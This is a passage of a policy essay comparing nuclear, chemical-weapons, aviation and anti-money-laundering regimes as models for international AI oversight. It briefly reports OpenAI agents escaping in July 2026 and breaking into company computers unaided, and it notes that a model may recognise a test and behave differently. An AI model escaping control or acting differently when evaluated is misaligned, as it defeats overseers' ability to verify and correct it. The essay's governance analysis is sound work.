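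| Material | Significant quantity | Time to make bomb parts |
|---|---|---|
| Plutonium metal | 8 kg of plutonium | 7–10 days |
| Highly enriched uranium metal | 25 kg of uranium-235 | 7–10 days |
| Plutonium in spent fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | 1–3 months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | 3–12 months |

The times determine how often inspectors need to visit. An IAEA (2025) report on Iran gives one month as the goal for detecting the loss of a significant quantity of highly enriched uranium. Some critics think the amounts are far too large and would cut those for plutonium and highly enriched uranium to about an eighth of their current size.

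Measurement is also imprecise. If a large plant processes 8,000 kg of plutonium a year and measures it to within 1%, the uncertainty is 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors therefore put tamper-proof seals on containers, install cameras and take surface samples, which can reveal traces of undeclared work.

IAEA safeguards work only where inspectors have access. Under a basic safeguards agreement, routine inspections cover agreed points in declared facilities. A supplementary agreement, the Additional Protocol, extends access to every building on a nuclear site and lets inspectors take samples at other locations. The IAEA usually gives at least 24 hours' notice of a visit under the Protocol, or two hours if its inspectors are already at the site. States can protect unrelated secrets through managed access. The Protocol also requires states to report on uranium mines, nuclear research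 and the manufacture of sensitive equipment. In September 2022, 181 states had a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force but only 141 had an Additional Protocol, according to the IAEA.

### From an inspector's report to a veto

A suspected breach passes through four stages:

1. Inspectors report it to the Director General, who informs the Board of Governors.
2. The Board, which has 35 member states, decides whether the state has broken its agreement. A simple majority is enough, and no state has a veto.
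3. The Board calls on the state to correct the breach and reports the case to the UN Security Council and General Assembly.
4. The Security Council can demand compliance, impose sanctions or authorise force, unless one of its five permanent members vetoes the resolution.

The agency's own penalties are slight. If a state does not correct a breach, the Board may suspend or end the agency's assistance (Fisher, 2023). It can also ask for the return of material and equipment and suspend the state's privileges as a member. In 2007 the Board suspended 22 technical aid projects in Iran, but Iran continued enriching uranium.

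Better inspection therefore has a limited effect on whether a state faces sanctions. If inspectors have an 80% chance of catching a breach, the Board a 90% chance of referring it, and the Security Council a 25% chance of imposing sanctions, a breach leads to sanctions 18% of the time. Perfect inspection would raise that to only 22.5%, while a Council that acted half the time would double it to 36%. Most proposals for an AI agency concentrate on inspection, probably because it is easier to design an inspection system than to make states willing to impose sanctions.

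### Iraq and North Korea

Iraq had a comprehensive safeguards agreement, and inspectors regularly visited its nuclear research centre at Tuwaitha. They checked what Iraq had declared and found nothing seriously wrong. After Iraq lost the Gulf War in 1991, the Security Council gave the agency the right to search anywhere. Inspectors discovered a large secret programme to enrich uranium, some of it in other buildings at Tuwaitha. In July the Board ruled that Iraq had broken its agreement.

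The agency spent the next few years developing ways to find undeclared sites, and its Board approved the Model Additional Protocol in 1997. An AI inspectorate would repeat the original mistake if it visited only the data centres a government had declared.

Iraq also shows that inspectors can be right and still not change what states do. In March 2003 the agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived nuclear weapons programme. The United States and its allies invaded that month anyway, and their own searches later found no such programme.

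North Korea had less to fear from the Security Council. In 1992 the country declared that it had separated a small amount of plutonium once, but the agency's analysis of samples pointed to several occasions. In February 1993 the agency asked to inspect two undeclared sites. North Korea refused, and in March it announced that it would leave the NPT. The Board referred the case to the Council in April. China opposed sanctions, and the Council's resolution in May only called on North Korea to reconsider.

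North Korea suspended its withdrawal and in 1994 agreed with the United States to freeze its plutonium programme. That deal collapsed in 2002. North Korea expelled the inspectors that December and announced in January 2003 that it was leaving the treaty. The Board referred North Korea to the Council again in February, but the Council did not impose major sanctions until October 2006, days after the country's first nuclear test. The IAEA's *Safeguards in 2025* still lists being ready to return if North Korea asks as one of the agency's aims.

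The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) lets a state leave on three months' notice. An AI treaty with the same clause would let a government import chips as a member, withdraw, and use them as it liked. The treaty would need terms that still bind a state after it withdraws, such as a duty to return the chips or keep them open to inspection.

### Iran since June 2025

An opposition group exposed secret nuclear sites in Iran in 2002. The Board found a breach in September 2005 and first reported Iran to the Security Council in February 2006. The Council demanded in July that Iran stop enriching uranium and imposed sanctions in December, according to NIAC, an Iranian-American advocacy group. Iran did not comply with most of the Council's demands between 2006 and 2010, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran's Nuclear Program* (2019). It accepted strict limits in a 2015 deal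 with six powers that eased the sanctions. The United States left the deal in 2018.

The 2015 Iran nuclear deal was designed so that a veto could not block the return of sanctions. If a participant complained of a serious breach, the old UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Security Council passed a resolution to keep them lifted, which any permanent member could veto. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" procedure in August 2025, and the sanctions returned in September. Russia and China disputed the procedure's validity. An AI treaty could adopt a similar rule, but a state that expected to be its target would have to accept it in advance.

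By then Iran was at odds with the inspectors. On 12 June 2025 the Board had again found it in breach of its safeguards agreement. Israel began bombing Iran the next day, and the United States joined in on 22 June. Murphy (2026) reports in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume* that the strikes destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three known working enrichment plants. Iran has not let inspectors into the bombed sites since.

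Inspectors were due to visit a new enrichment plant at Isfahan on the day the bombing started. They have never seen it, and the agency does not know exactly where it is or whether it contains nuclear material, according to Associated Press' *Iran tells UN nuclear agency that monitoring cannot proceed* (2026). By November 2025 inspectors had returned to many undamaged facilities, but the United States and Israel attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026.

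In June 2026 the Board called on Iran to declare its remaining enriched uranium and let inspectors verify it (The Express Tribune, 2026). On 9 September, almost 15 months after finding Iran in breach, the Board referred it to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years (Gauquelin and Zappei, 2026, *IAEA board refers Iran to UN Security Council*). Diplomats at the meeting said the vote was 23 to 3, with 8 abstentions, and that Russia, China and Niger voted against (Al-Monitor, 2026). Russia and China could not stop the referral, but either can veto new sanctions.

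In November Iran told the agency that talks on monitoring could not proceed while President Trump was threatening to attack its nuclear sites. The only inspections in the previous quarter were at the Bushehr power plant. Before the strikes Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, and inspectors do not know where it is now. It contains about 265 kg of uranium-235, or more than ten significant quantities. Inspectors should verify such material every month, so they have missed about 17 checks in a row. Euronews' *Iran MPs debate possible shift in nuclear doctrine and exit from NPT* (2026) reports that Iranian members of parliament are debating whether to leave the NPT.

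The strikes did far more damage to Iran's enrichment plants than the UN sanctions had, but because of them the agency also lost its knowledge of the most dangerous material. It is too early to know whether the strikes made an Iranian bomb less likely, but they have given other governments a reason to worry about what inspectors learn. Iran has pressed the agency to keep information about its programme confidential, and complained about an American reward of up to $20 million for such information. China might have similar fears about declaring its data centres. The largest are visible from space, but details of their power supply and security would help an attacker.

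### The bargain and who escaped it

Most states accepted inspection because they gained from it. The NPT recognises their right to peaceful nuclear technology, and the agency helps them use it in medicine, farming and energy. They also gained some assurance that their neighbours were not building bombs. The main suppliers added pressure in the 1970s by agreeing guidelines under which a state without nuclear weapons can buy reactors, fuel and certain equipment only if it accepts safeguards on them. This condition applied to some states before they joined the treaty.

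The NPT has treated states unequally from the start. It recognises five nuclear-weapon states: China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States. They promised to pursue disarmament but set no deadline. The treaty does not require them to accept safeguards, although all five volunteered some civilian sites, as the Arms Control Association explains. The agency can choose sites to inspect only from the list each state provides. India, Israel and Pakistan never joined the treaty and accept inspection only of particular items and facilities. The United States, which the treaty allows to keep nuclear weapons, and Israel, which is outside it, have both bombed Iran over its nuclear programme.

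An AI agreement could offer chips and access to frontier models in place of reactors. This would probably attract many governments that cannot build large data centres themselves. But the offer is worth less if they can download a nearly equivalent model for free.

### Where the comparison with AI holds

Miles Brundage, a former policy researcher at OpenAI, defends the idea of an AI agency in *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an “IAEA for AI”*. He thinks it would need access to the largest data centres and a reputation for neutral expertise. He argues that its work would be easier than the IAEA's in one respect, because there are nine nuclear powers but only one TSMC and one ASML. Inspectors could count chips somewhat as they count nuclear material.

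Supporters can also borrow some of the IAEA's tools without copying the whole agency. *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examined 24 of them. The most promising was the agency's database of public information, which collects news, scientific papers and company announcements twice a day for analysts to check. Independent researchers could build a similar database for AI without permission from any government or developer. A compulsory inventory of the hardware in every data centre would be much harder to set up, because it needs an authority that can compel companies to report.

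The IAEA's work on accidents may be even easier to copy. Lawfare notes that the agency coordinates information during nuclear emergencies and helps countries ask for assistance. A similar centre for AI could have warned other governments when OpenAI's agents escaped in July 2026, if OpenAI had told it promptly.

### Copies, companies and speed

The 2025 AI Frontiers commentary *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* rejects the model on three grounds: AI has far more uses than nuclear technology, no input to it is as controllable as plutonium or enriched uranium, and its strategic value rises gradually, whereas a state either has nuclear weapons or does not. It recommends building on existing bodies, such as the International Civil Aviation Organization.

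Chips will still give inspectors a good starting point for some years, but smuggling, China's own chip industry and better training methods are all weakening control over them. A uranium bomb, by contrast, will always need enriched uranium.

The argument from gradual value is weaker. A technology can improve steadily and still become dangerous at a particular level, such as when a model can break into a company's computers without human help. OpenAI's agents have done that since the commentary appeared.

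The variety of uses also makes a model's danger harder to measure. Inspectors can measure how much uranium-235 a sample contains, but the same AI model can help both a doctor and a hacker. AMC Insights (2026), a publication from Uppsala University, observes that AI inspectors would have to judge whether a capability is dangerous, while older inspectorates could often just check whether a substance was present. Without a settled science of testing, such judgments would be hard to defend in a dispute between governments.

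The most serious difference between nuclear material and AI models is probably that models can be copied. A stock count can reveal that someone has removed 10 kg of plutonium, but it would not reveal the theft of a model's weights by copying, because the original stays untouched. Inspectors would have to watch the chips used to train and run models, and they would find it hard to trace a copy running on a small number of them.

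An AI agency would also have to work faster than the IAEA. The IAEA's figures for uranium have stayed the same since 1980, according to Moore (*The IAEA's "Significant Quantity"*, 2025), whereas a threshold based on training compute would need frequent cuts as training methods improve. Inspectors would also have less time to react. The 2015 deal aimed to keep Iran about a year away from having a bomb, but Brundage warns that a critical change to an AI system, such as switching off a safety feature, could take hours or even seconds. The IAEA carries out a little over two checks per site each year. An AI agency would have far fewer sites to cover, so it could station inspectors at them permanently.

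Hiring those inspectors would be expensive. AMC Insights estimates that nuclear and chemical weapons inspectors earn $80,000 to $130,000 a year, while senior frontier AI engineers earn perhaps $500,000 to $3 million. Two hundred inspectors at $1 million each would cost $200 million a year. That is far less than the largest data centres cost, but UN member states are not used to paying international staff such salaries.

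Private companies already run many of the nuclear plants that the IAEA inspects, so private ownership of AI developers matters less than it may seem. The bigger difference is in who might be cheating. IAEA inspectors mainly worry that a government is hiding a weapons programme, perhaps with an operator's help. With AI, a government may know as little as the inspectors do about what a developer is doing, and could then welcome their help. But the same government might conceal a military AI project, so an AI agency would have to guard against cheating by both developers and governments.

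### Inspecting states that can veto

The IAEA's toughest inspections apply to states that do not have nuclear weapons. An AI agency would have to concentrate on the two main states that host AI developers, both of which have vetoes on the UN Security Council. Either could veto sanctions against itself, because the UN Charter requires a party to a dispute to abstain only from some votes on peaceful settlement.

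The United States and China might therefore prefer to copy the NPT's inequality, exempting themselves and inspecting everyone else. This could slow the spread of dangerous models to other countries, but it would leave most frontier development unchecked. Other governments would also have good reason to refuse to join.

An agency that also inspected the United States and China could restrict chip exports as part of the penalty that the IAEA lacks. If the agency found a breach, chip exports to the offender would stop automatically unless members voted to resume them, as with snapback. This would hurt most states that import chips and, for now, China. It would hurt the United States much less, because American companies design most of the chips, unless Taiwan and the Netherlands were willing to cut off their most important ally.

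## The chemical weapons inspectorate: inspection of private plants

A company that makes ink or pesticides may use the same ingredients as a chemical weapons programme. The Chemical Weapons Convention, in force since 1997, therefore opens commercial plants to international inspectors. They work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague. Its 193 member states include the United States and China, and only Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside. Members declared more than 72,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, according to WFUNA's *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), and by July 2023 the OPCW had verified the destruction of all of them.

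### What companies must declare

The Convention bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon. Three lists, called schedules, cover the chemicals that need the closest monitoring, and a fourth category covers most other organic chemicals. A company must declare a plant if its production exceeds one level, and inspectors may visit if it exceeds a second, usually higher level. The production levels below come from OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, and the inspection figures come from OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Executive Council* (2026).

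| Category | Examples | Declaration above (per year) | Inspection above (per year) | Inspections in 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1: weapons with almost no other use | Sarin, VX, ricin | 100 g in most cases | Every declared facility | 11 |
| Schedule 2: ingredients with modest commercial use | Thiodiglycol, used in mustard gas and some inks | 1 kg, 100 kg or 1 tonne, depending on the chemical | Ten times the declaration level | 49 |
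| Schedule 3: chemicals that industry uses in bulk | Phosgene, hydrogen cyanide | 30 tonnes | 200 tonnes | 10 |
| Other organic chemicals | Many ordinary products | 200 tonnes, or 30 tonnes if they contain phosphorus, sulphur or fluorine | 200 tonnes | 130 |

The schedules determine which plants get inspected, but the ban also covers toxic chemicals that aren't on them. In February 2026, five European governments concluded that someone had poisoned the Russian opposition leader Alexei Navalny with epibatidine, a frog toxin that isn't on any of the schedules. The OPCW's Director-General replied that using any toxic chemical to kill counts as using a chemical weapon. The broad ban matters because the lists change slowly. Members didn't add the Novichok nerve agents to Schedule 1 until November 2019, 20 months after a Novichok attack in Salisbury, England.

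### Inside the plant

Inspectors visit each Schedule 2 site once and then return as often as its risk warrants. For Schedule 3 and other organic chemicals, software picks sites at random, weighted by geography and by what the OPCW knows about each plant. The yearly limit on these inspections in any state is three plus 5% of its declared sites, up to a maximum of 20. A country with 100 sites can receive up to eight inspections a year, equal to 8% of its sites, while one with 1,000 can receive up to 20, or 2%. A similar cap for AI would favour the United States and China because they have the most to inspect.

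Companies get 48 hours' notice of a Schedule 2 inspection and 120 hours' notice of random inspections. Inspectors tour the plant, compare its equipment and records with the declaration, and look for signs of undeclared scheduled chemicals. They can ask for samples, which the plant's own staff usually take while the inspectors watch. The inspectors' instruments can compare a sample with a library that contains only scheduled and related chemicals, so inspectors can detect sarin without learning how to make a company's new medicine. Sampling is rare, and the OPCW planned six sampling missions for 2025.

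Under managed access, a plant may protect other secrets by covering control panels, removing sensitive papers and logging off its computers. It may also ask inspectors to choose a certain number of buildings at random instead of entering them all. If the plant hides something relevant, the state must make every reasonable effort to show in another way that the plant is complying. The Convention's annex on confidential information is as binding as the treaty itself, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis*. Governments also send escorts, and guidance from India's National Authority CWC makes protecting the plant's confidential information part of the escorts' job.

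In 2025 the OPCW carried out 200 industry inspections in 39 states. Roughly 5,000 sites are open to inspection, so the average site had about a 4% chance of a visit. The organisation plans 210 inspections in 2026 and 241 in 2027. Its budget, about two-fifths of which pays for verification, is €82.9 million for 2026 and €82.0 million for 2027 (OPCW, 2025). Paying 200 AI inspectors $1 million a year each would cost roughly twice the OPCW's entire annual budget. Payments to the OPCW also arrive late, and in October 2025 this forced it to use up its reserve, which covers only about five weeks of work.

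### The American law and its exceptions

The Convention requires each member to apply its rules to companies through national law. The Department for Energy Security and Net Zero's *Annual Report for 2025 on the Operation of the Chemical Weapons Act* describes how Britain's Chemical Weapons Act 1996 does this through declarations, inspections and licences. But in late 2025, only 131 members had comprehensive laws, while 62 had partial laws or none, according to OPCW's *Opening Statement by the Director-General to the Thirtieth Session of the Conference* (2025). A company in one of those 62 states may be free to ignore rules that its government has accepted.

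The US Senate approved the treaty in April 1997 by 74 votes to 26. Congress passed the implementing act in October 1998, and American companies did not have to file declarations until 2000. In the meantime, inspectors visited their foreign competitors but not them.

The act makes it a crime to produce or possess chemical weapons and originally set a fine of up to $25,000 for obstructing an inspection. The US Constitution restricts searches of private property, so officials need a warrant if a company refuses entry. An administrative warrant is enough for a routine inspection, but officials must show probable cause for a challenge inspection, which follows an accusation by another state.

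The Convention does not allow reservations to its articles, but the United States wrote exceptions into its own rules. Samples may not leave the country for analysis, and the president can refuse any inspection that may threaten national security, even though the treaty does not let a state refuse a challenge inspection. Congress would probably want a similar exception in an AI treaty. Since leading developers work for the armed forces, a president could use it to keep inspectors out of the most important companies.

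### Why the industry wanted the treaty

Chemical companies advised governments throughout the negotiations in Geneva. In Canberra in 1989, their representatives met officials from dozens of countries and supported a complete ban. Governments held trial inspections at commercial plants, which showed companies what inspectors would need to see and which secrets needed protection. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, the main American trade group, helped work out the rules on confidentiality.

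By 1997 the association was lobbying the Senate to ratify. Opponents, led by Senator Jesse Helms, argued that inspections would burden American companies and expose their secrets while rogue states cheated. The association replied that its members could accept the inspections but would lose business if the United States did not join. From 2000, countries in the Convention could no longer trade Schedule 2 chemicals with countries outside it, and they needed a certificate from the buyer's government to export Schedule 3 chemicals to those countries. The association estimated that American producers could lose up to $600 million a year in exports.

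That was only about 1% of the industry's exports, but complying cost even less, since hardly any company made money from chemical weapons. The industry also wanted to avoid another scandal after Western companies sold Iraq ingredients and equipment for its chemical weapons in the 1980s.

### Challenge inspections

Routine inspections cover only plants that a state has declared. A member that suspects another of cheating can request a challenge inspection of any site, declared or not, according to the Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The accused state may get only 12 hours' notice before the team arrives in the country, and it has no right to refuse, according to Wasil and colleagues. The OPCW's Executive Council of 41 member states can stop the inspection only if three-quarters of them vote to do so within 12 hours.

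Despite the short notice, the state can keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive, although they can watch the exits sooner. That is enough time to clean a small laboratory, though not to dismantle a factory, and an AI developer could delete a forbidden model in minutes.

Gade (2013), a former chief inspector, calls challenge inspection the Convention's most significant aspect, but no member has ever requested one, probably for political reasons. A request is an open accusation, and the accused state can respond with a request of its own. The accuser may also have to reveal how it obtained its intelligence. If inspectors find nothing, a guilty state can claim that they have cleared it.

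States have gentler options. In 2025 Benin, Chad and Mauritania asked Sudan to clarify allegations that chemical weapons had been used in its civil war. Ukraine asked for technical help, and after three visits OPCW laboratories confirmed that samples from the battlefield contained the riot control agent CS, which the Convention bans as a method of warfare. The visits did not establish who had used it. The OPCW's staff can open such a case only if a government asks.

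An AI inspectorate could avoid this problem by giving every member a yearly quota of short-notice inspections, as the American and Soviet missile treaties did. Requesting an inspection would then be routine rather than an accusation. The inspectorate could also let its own staff start an inspection when they find a discrepancy.

### Syria

Syria joined the Convention in 2013 to avert American air strikes, after a chemical attack on the Damascus suburb of Eastern Ghouta killed more than 1,000 people, according to US intelligence. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and by June 2014, during a civil war, ships had carried most of them abroad for destruction. The OPCW has also verified the destruction of all 27 production facilities that Syria declared (OPCW, 2026). This was a considerable achievement, but Syria's declaration was incomplete and chemical attacks continued.

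At first the OPCW could establish that someone had used chemical weapons but not who. A joint team with the United Nations could name the attackers until Russia vetoed its renewal in 2017. In June 2018 the OPCW's members voted to give that power in Syria to the organisation itself. Russia objected, but it has no veto in the OPCW. The new investigators found that the Syrian air force had used sarin and chlorine in three attacks in 2017. Such work can be very slow. Their fifth report, on an attack in Kafr Zeita in October 2016, appeared in January 2026.

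In April 2021 members suspended Syria's rights to vote, stand for the Executive Council and hold office in the organisation. No member had received this penalty before, according to Naharnet's *Chemical weapons watchdog reinstates Syria's voting rights* (2026). The penalty was very mild for gassing civilians, and it did not persuade President Bashar al-Assad to cooperate.

Inspectors gained real access only after rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024. By March 2026 they had visited 20 of the more than 100 undeclared locations that may have played a part in his programme. Evidence could still disappear before they examined it. In January 2026 inspectors went to a base near Aleppo to examine 75 undeclared cylinders, but were told that the cylinders had been removed a month earlier and reportedly destroyed at a scrapyard.

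By May inspectors had found dozens of chemical bombs and rockets. The OPCW's Executive Council restored Syria's voting rights by consensus on 9 July (Taha, *Syria regains voting rights at chemical weapons watchdog*, 2026). In August the OPCW verified the destruction of 42 aerial bombs, the first Syrian chemical munitions destroyed under its supervision since 2014 (L'Orient Today, *Syria begins destroying Assad-era chemical weapon materials*, 2026). Syria announced the destruction of a first chemical missile on 26 November (Shatta, *La Syrie démantèle l’héritage des armes chimiques*, 2026).

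The OPCW could name the attackers in Syria because no single state could block it. Nuclear sanctions are harder to impose because the IAEA depends on the Security Council, where any permanent member can veto them. But the OPCW's penalties were too weak to change what Syria did. An AI body could copy the OPCW's voting rules, but it would need stronger penalties.

### What AI developers could take from the chemical industry

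The Convention's two production levels would transfer easily to AI training compute. Developers might have to declare any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP and admit inspectors for any above 10²⁶. Inspectors would then know which companies were approaching the higher level. A general ban on, say, building a model to carry out cyberattacks on hospitals could apply to models of any size, just as the Convention covers poisons not listed in its schedules.

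AI inspectors could also borrow the idea of an instrument that recognises only forbidden substances, by running a fixed set of tests on the developer's own computers and leaving with the results but not the model. Governments would not need a treaty to try this. Anthropic and OpenAI already admit some outside evaluators, so officials could join those evaluators for trial inspections and learn what makes a procedure fair.

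A common rule would also benefit careful developers, because rivals could no longer gain by skipping the tests. A ban on selling advanced chips to non-members could give companies the same reason to support a treaty as American chemical producers had in 1997.

However, the most important difference is probably that the chemical industry gave up something it did not sell, while limits on frontier models would restrict AI developers' main product. If the chance of detection is 4%, a penalty has to exceed 25 times the gain from a breach to deter it. Such a low chance of detection is enough in an industry where few companies want to make nerve agents. For an AI developer that stands to gain €2 billion from a breach, the penalty would have to exceed €50 billion.

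Because there are few frontier AI developers, inspectors could visit each one often. Spread over ten companies, the OPCW's 200 yearly inspections would allow 20 visits to each. But governments would resist these inspections more strongly, because they see their leading AI developers as strategic assets, while a typical chemical plant has little political importance. With so few companies, everyone could also guess which one any published findings concerned.

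AI secrets are worth more than chemical ones and are easier to use. A thief needs a factory to use a stolen chemical process but can run stolen model weights on rented chips. An AI inspectorate would itself be a target. The OPCW blocked over 17,000 potentially malicious emails in about five months, and it holds nothing as valuable as a frontier model. Inspectors should therefore never leave with copies of the weights.

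Compliance is also harder to establish. A second laboratory can repeat a chemical analysis, but a model that does nothing dangerous in a test may still be dangerous, because the testers may have asked the wrong questions or the model may have recognised the test and behaved differently. An AI treaty that regulated what developers do, such as keeping untested models off the internet and storing complete records of their actions, would be easier to verify than one that only required models to be safe.

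## Aviation and financial blacklists: market access as the sanction

The OPCW can inspect a chemical plant but can do little to punish a state that cheats. The international bodies that deal with aviation safety and money laundering have no greater powers, yet most governments work hard to satisfy them because other states restrict market access for airlines and banks from countries that supervise them badly.

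### Aviation audits and airline bans

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) is a UN agency with 193 member states, including the United States and China. It sets minimum standards in areas such as pilot licensing and aircraft maintenance. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) describes these standards as "presumptively binding" on members, although a state can opt out of one by notifying ICAO that its own rules differ. States apply the standards to airlines through national law.

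ICAO audits national regulators, not airlines. Its auditors check whether a state has adequate laws and enough trained inspectors, and publish the results. If the state cannot properly oversee its airlines, airports or aircraft, ICAO can declare a "significant safety concern". ICAO's member states can then ground planes, although ICAO itself cannot. When ICAO's auditors found serious problems in Thailand in 2015, Japan and South Korea stopped Thai airlines from adding flights.

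The United States also assesses foreign aviation regulators itself. The FAA's *International Aviation Safety Assessment (IASA) Program* covers countries whose airlines fly to the United States or share flight codes with American airlines. Countries whose regulators meet ICAO standards are in Category 1, and the rest are in Category 2. Airlines from a Category 2 country can usually keep their existing flights to the United States, under closer inspection, but cannot add new ones.

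The EU's sanction is harsher. Since 2006 the European Commission has published a list of airlines that may not fly to, from or within the EU. In June 2025 the list included 169 airlines, 142 of them banned because regulators in 17 countries did not supervise them properly. The Commission can readmit airlines one at a time. It banned every Indonesian airline in 2007, let Garuda and a few others return in 2009, and lifted the last bans in 2018.

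### Mexico's downgrade

The FAA moved Mexico to Category 2 in May 2021. Mexican airlines could not add American routes, and American airlines had to stop selling seats on Mexican flights under their own codes. This was a particular problem for Aeroméxico, whose partner Delta had sold many of its seats that way. Travel between the two countries was recovering from the pandemic, so American airlines could expand while their Mexican competitors could not.

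Mexico amended its aviation law, and the FAA sent experts several times to help the Mexican regulator. Mexico returned to Category 1 on 14 September 2023, almost 28 months after the downgrade. The FAA's *Federal Aviation Administration Returns Mexico to Highest Aviation Safety Status* (2023) confirmed that Mexican airlines could add routes again and American airlines could resume codesharing with them.

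The airlines lost business because of their regulator's failings, which gave them a reason to lobby for stricter supervision of themselves, though companies more often lobby for looser supervision.

Mexico may lose its Category 1 rating again. The FAA assessed its aviation regulator from 10 to 14 August 2026 (LatinNews' *FAA concludes air safety assessment for Mexico* (2026)) and found 21 gaps. Mexico must close them by December for its airlines to keep the right to add US flights (The Rio Times' *US Audit Flags 21 Gaps in Mexico Air Safety* (2026)). The FAA will decide in February 2027, and Mexico stays in Category 1 until then (El Imparcial's *México conserva la Categoría 1 de seguridad aérea* (2026)). In response to the threat, Mexico is already giving its regulator more money and 100 new staff (the German trade report *FAA-Herabstufung*).

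The US government also restricts Mexican airlines for reasons unrelated to safety. In October 2025 the Transportation Department withdrew approval for 13 of their routes in a dispute over access to Mexico City's airports. It has since reopened Mexico City routes, according to CAPA's *Mexican carriers continue to face uncertainty on transborder routes*. Such disputes make it easier for a government to dismiss a poor safety rating as protectionism.

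### The grey list and the black list

The Financial Action Task Force (FATF), which the G7 set up in 1989, writes the international standards against money laundering and terrorist financing. Its 40 recommendations are not a treaty, but more than 200 jurisdictions take part in its global network.

FATF checks compliance through mutual evaluations, in which experts from other countries compare a government's laws with the 40 recommendations. They then visit the country to judge whether its system achieves 11 outcomes, such as confiscating criminals' money. A country with poor results normally has a year to improve before FATF considers listing it.

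| List | Countries | What FATF asks other countries to do |
|---|---|---|
| Grey list | 22 in June 2026, of which four left in October | Take the country's weaknesses into account |
| Black list, extra checks | Myanmar | Examine business with the country more closely |
| Black list, countermeasures | Iran and North Korea | Restrict financial dealings with the country |

A country on the grey list agrees to an action plan with deadlines. Monaco joined the list in June 2024. Its reforms won preliminary approval in June 2026, but it still had to pass an on-site assessment (Tanti, 2026, *Monaco clears major hurdle in bid to exit FATF grey list*). FATF removed it on 30 October, after 28 months, about as long as Mexico's downgrade had lasted. At the same meeting, FATF criticised Vietnam's slow progress and warned that it would consider further steps (Finanssivalvonta, the Finnish regulator, *International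 cooperation*).

FATF has no power over banks, so national regulators pass its decisions on to them. The US Treasury's financial crimes office told American banks about the October changes and advised them to consider FATF's position when they reviewed their policies (Newsroom America's *FATF Removes Four Countries From Increased Monitoring List* (2026)). The European Commission keeps its own list of high-risk countries, and EU banks must make extra checks for those countries. Many companies also use FATF's lists directly when they score a customer's risk, according to ID-Pal, which sells identity-checking software. A bank in Frankfurt may therefore turn away a customer from Kenya, which is on the grey list, without being ordered to.

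### What a listing costs

In *The Impact of Gray-Listing on Capital Flows*, a 2021 working paper for the International Monetary Fund, Mizuho Kida and Simon Paetzold estimated that grey-listing reduced capital inflows by an average of 7.6% of GDP. They compared inflows with and without a listing across 89 emerging and developing countries from 2000 to 2017, using machine learning to help choose which other influences on investment to control for.

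The true effect may be smaller. Countries with weak financial supervision often have other problems that put investors off, and the method can control only for those that someone has measured. *The Impact of Anti-Money Laundering Regulation on Payment Flows* (2016), by Matthew Collin, Samantha Cook and Kimmo Soramäki, found that a listing reduced the number of bank payments a country received from abroad by up to 10%, with no change in the number it sent. Payments differ from investment, but a fall of that size suggests a moderate loss rather than a collapse.

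Either sanction is enough to get a government's attention. Countries' compliance with FATF's recommendations rose from 36% in 2012 to 76% in 2022, according to FATF figures cited by supporters of a similar system for AI. Those supporters concede that trends in money laundering itself are hard to measure. An AI body would have the same difficulty, because it could count new licensing laws much more easily than accidents it had prevented.

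### A certificate for countries

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) proposes an International AI Organization (IAIO) modelled on ICAO, FATF and the UN's shipping agency. Two of the paper's 12 authors worked at Microsoft. The IAIO would set minimum standards and certify countries that had put them into law and could enforce them. National regulators would remain responsible for licensing companies.

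The authors sketch three kinds of national licence:

- **Models** trained with more than, for example, 10²⁴ FLOP. The developer would describe its plans to the regulator in advance, and the developer or an outside evaluator would assess the risks.
- **Companies** that train models above a certain amount of compute. They would have to show that their security was good and that they had followed earlier rules.
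- **Data centres** with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. They would account for their chips, report frontier training and refuse service to unlicensed developers.

The model threshold is a tenth of the EU's. It would now cover many models well behind the frontier, though the authors expected regulators to adjust it.

Members would put pressure on uncertified countries with two trade bans. They would refuse to import products that contain AI from those countries or were developed using it, and they would refuse to export chips, models and other AI inputs to those countries.

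In the stronger version of the plan, a country would have to write both bans into its own law to get a certificate. Sanctions would then be the default, much as they were under the Iran nuclear deal's snapback procedure. The paper acknowledges that the plan could unravel if an important market left and others followed.

To support trade sanctions, the IAIO proposal cites a 2022 review of research on treaties by Steven Hoffman and colleagues, *International Treaties Have Mostly Failed to Produce Their Intended Effects*. Treaties on trade and finance were the main exception. The review also identified enforcement as the one design feature likely to make treaties on other subjects work better. These findings are encouraging for the IAIO, though an AI treaty with trade penalties is not the same as a treaty about trade.

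The plan would also help protect companies' secrets. National regulators would examine the most advanced developers and show the IAIO how they regulate, so international staff would rarely need to see a company's methods. Governments that could not afford a capable regulator could ask the IAIO to inspect companies for them. The system would not cover military AI.

### A developer in an uncertified state

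Suppose a country has three frontier developers, which together sell €10 billion of AI services a year to IAIO members. The smallest sells €2 billion of that. It skips the required safety tests to release a model early, gains another €2 billion from the early release, and the national regulator does nothing.

IAIO auditors discover this and give the government a deadline. The government misses it and loses its certificate. Members then ban the AI services of all three developers, along with foreign products built on their models, and stop selling chips to the country. The bans last until the regulator passes a new audit, which in this example takes a year.

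If the chance of detection is 40%, the careless developer expects to lose 40% of €2 billion, or €0.8 billion. That is less than it gains by skipping the tests, so it would still skip them. The country's developers as a group, however, expect to lose €4 billion, twice what the breach is worth. The sanction therefore does not deter the developer directly, but it gives the government a good reason to control the developer, and it works only if the government is able and willing to do so.

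It is also unfair to the two careful developers, which would lose €8 billion of sales for something they did not do. The IAIO could readmit them individually, as the EU did with Garuda, but they would then have less reason to press their government for reform.

### Shutting out the largest states

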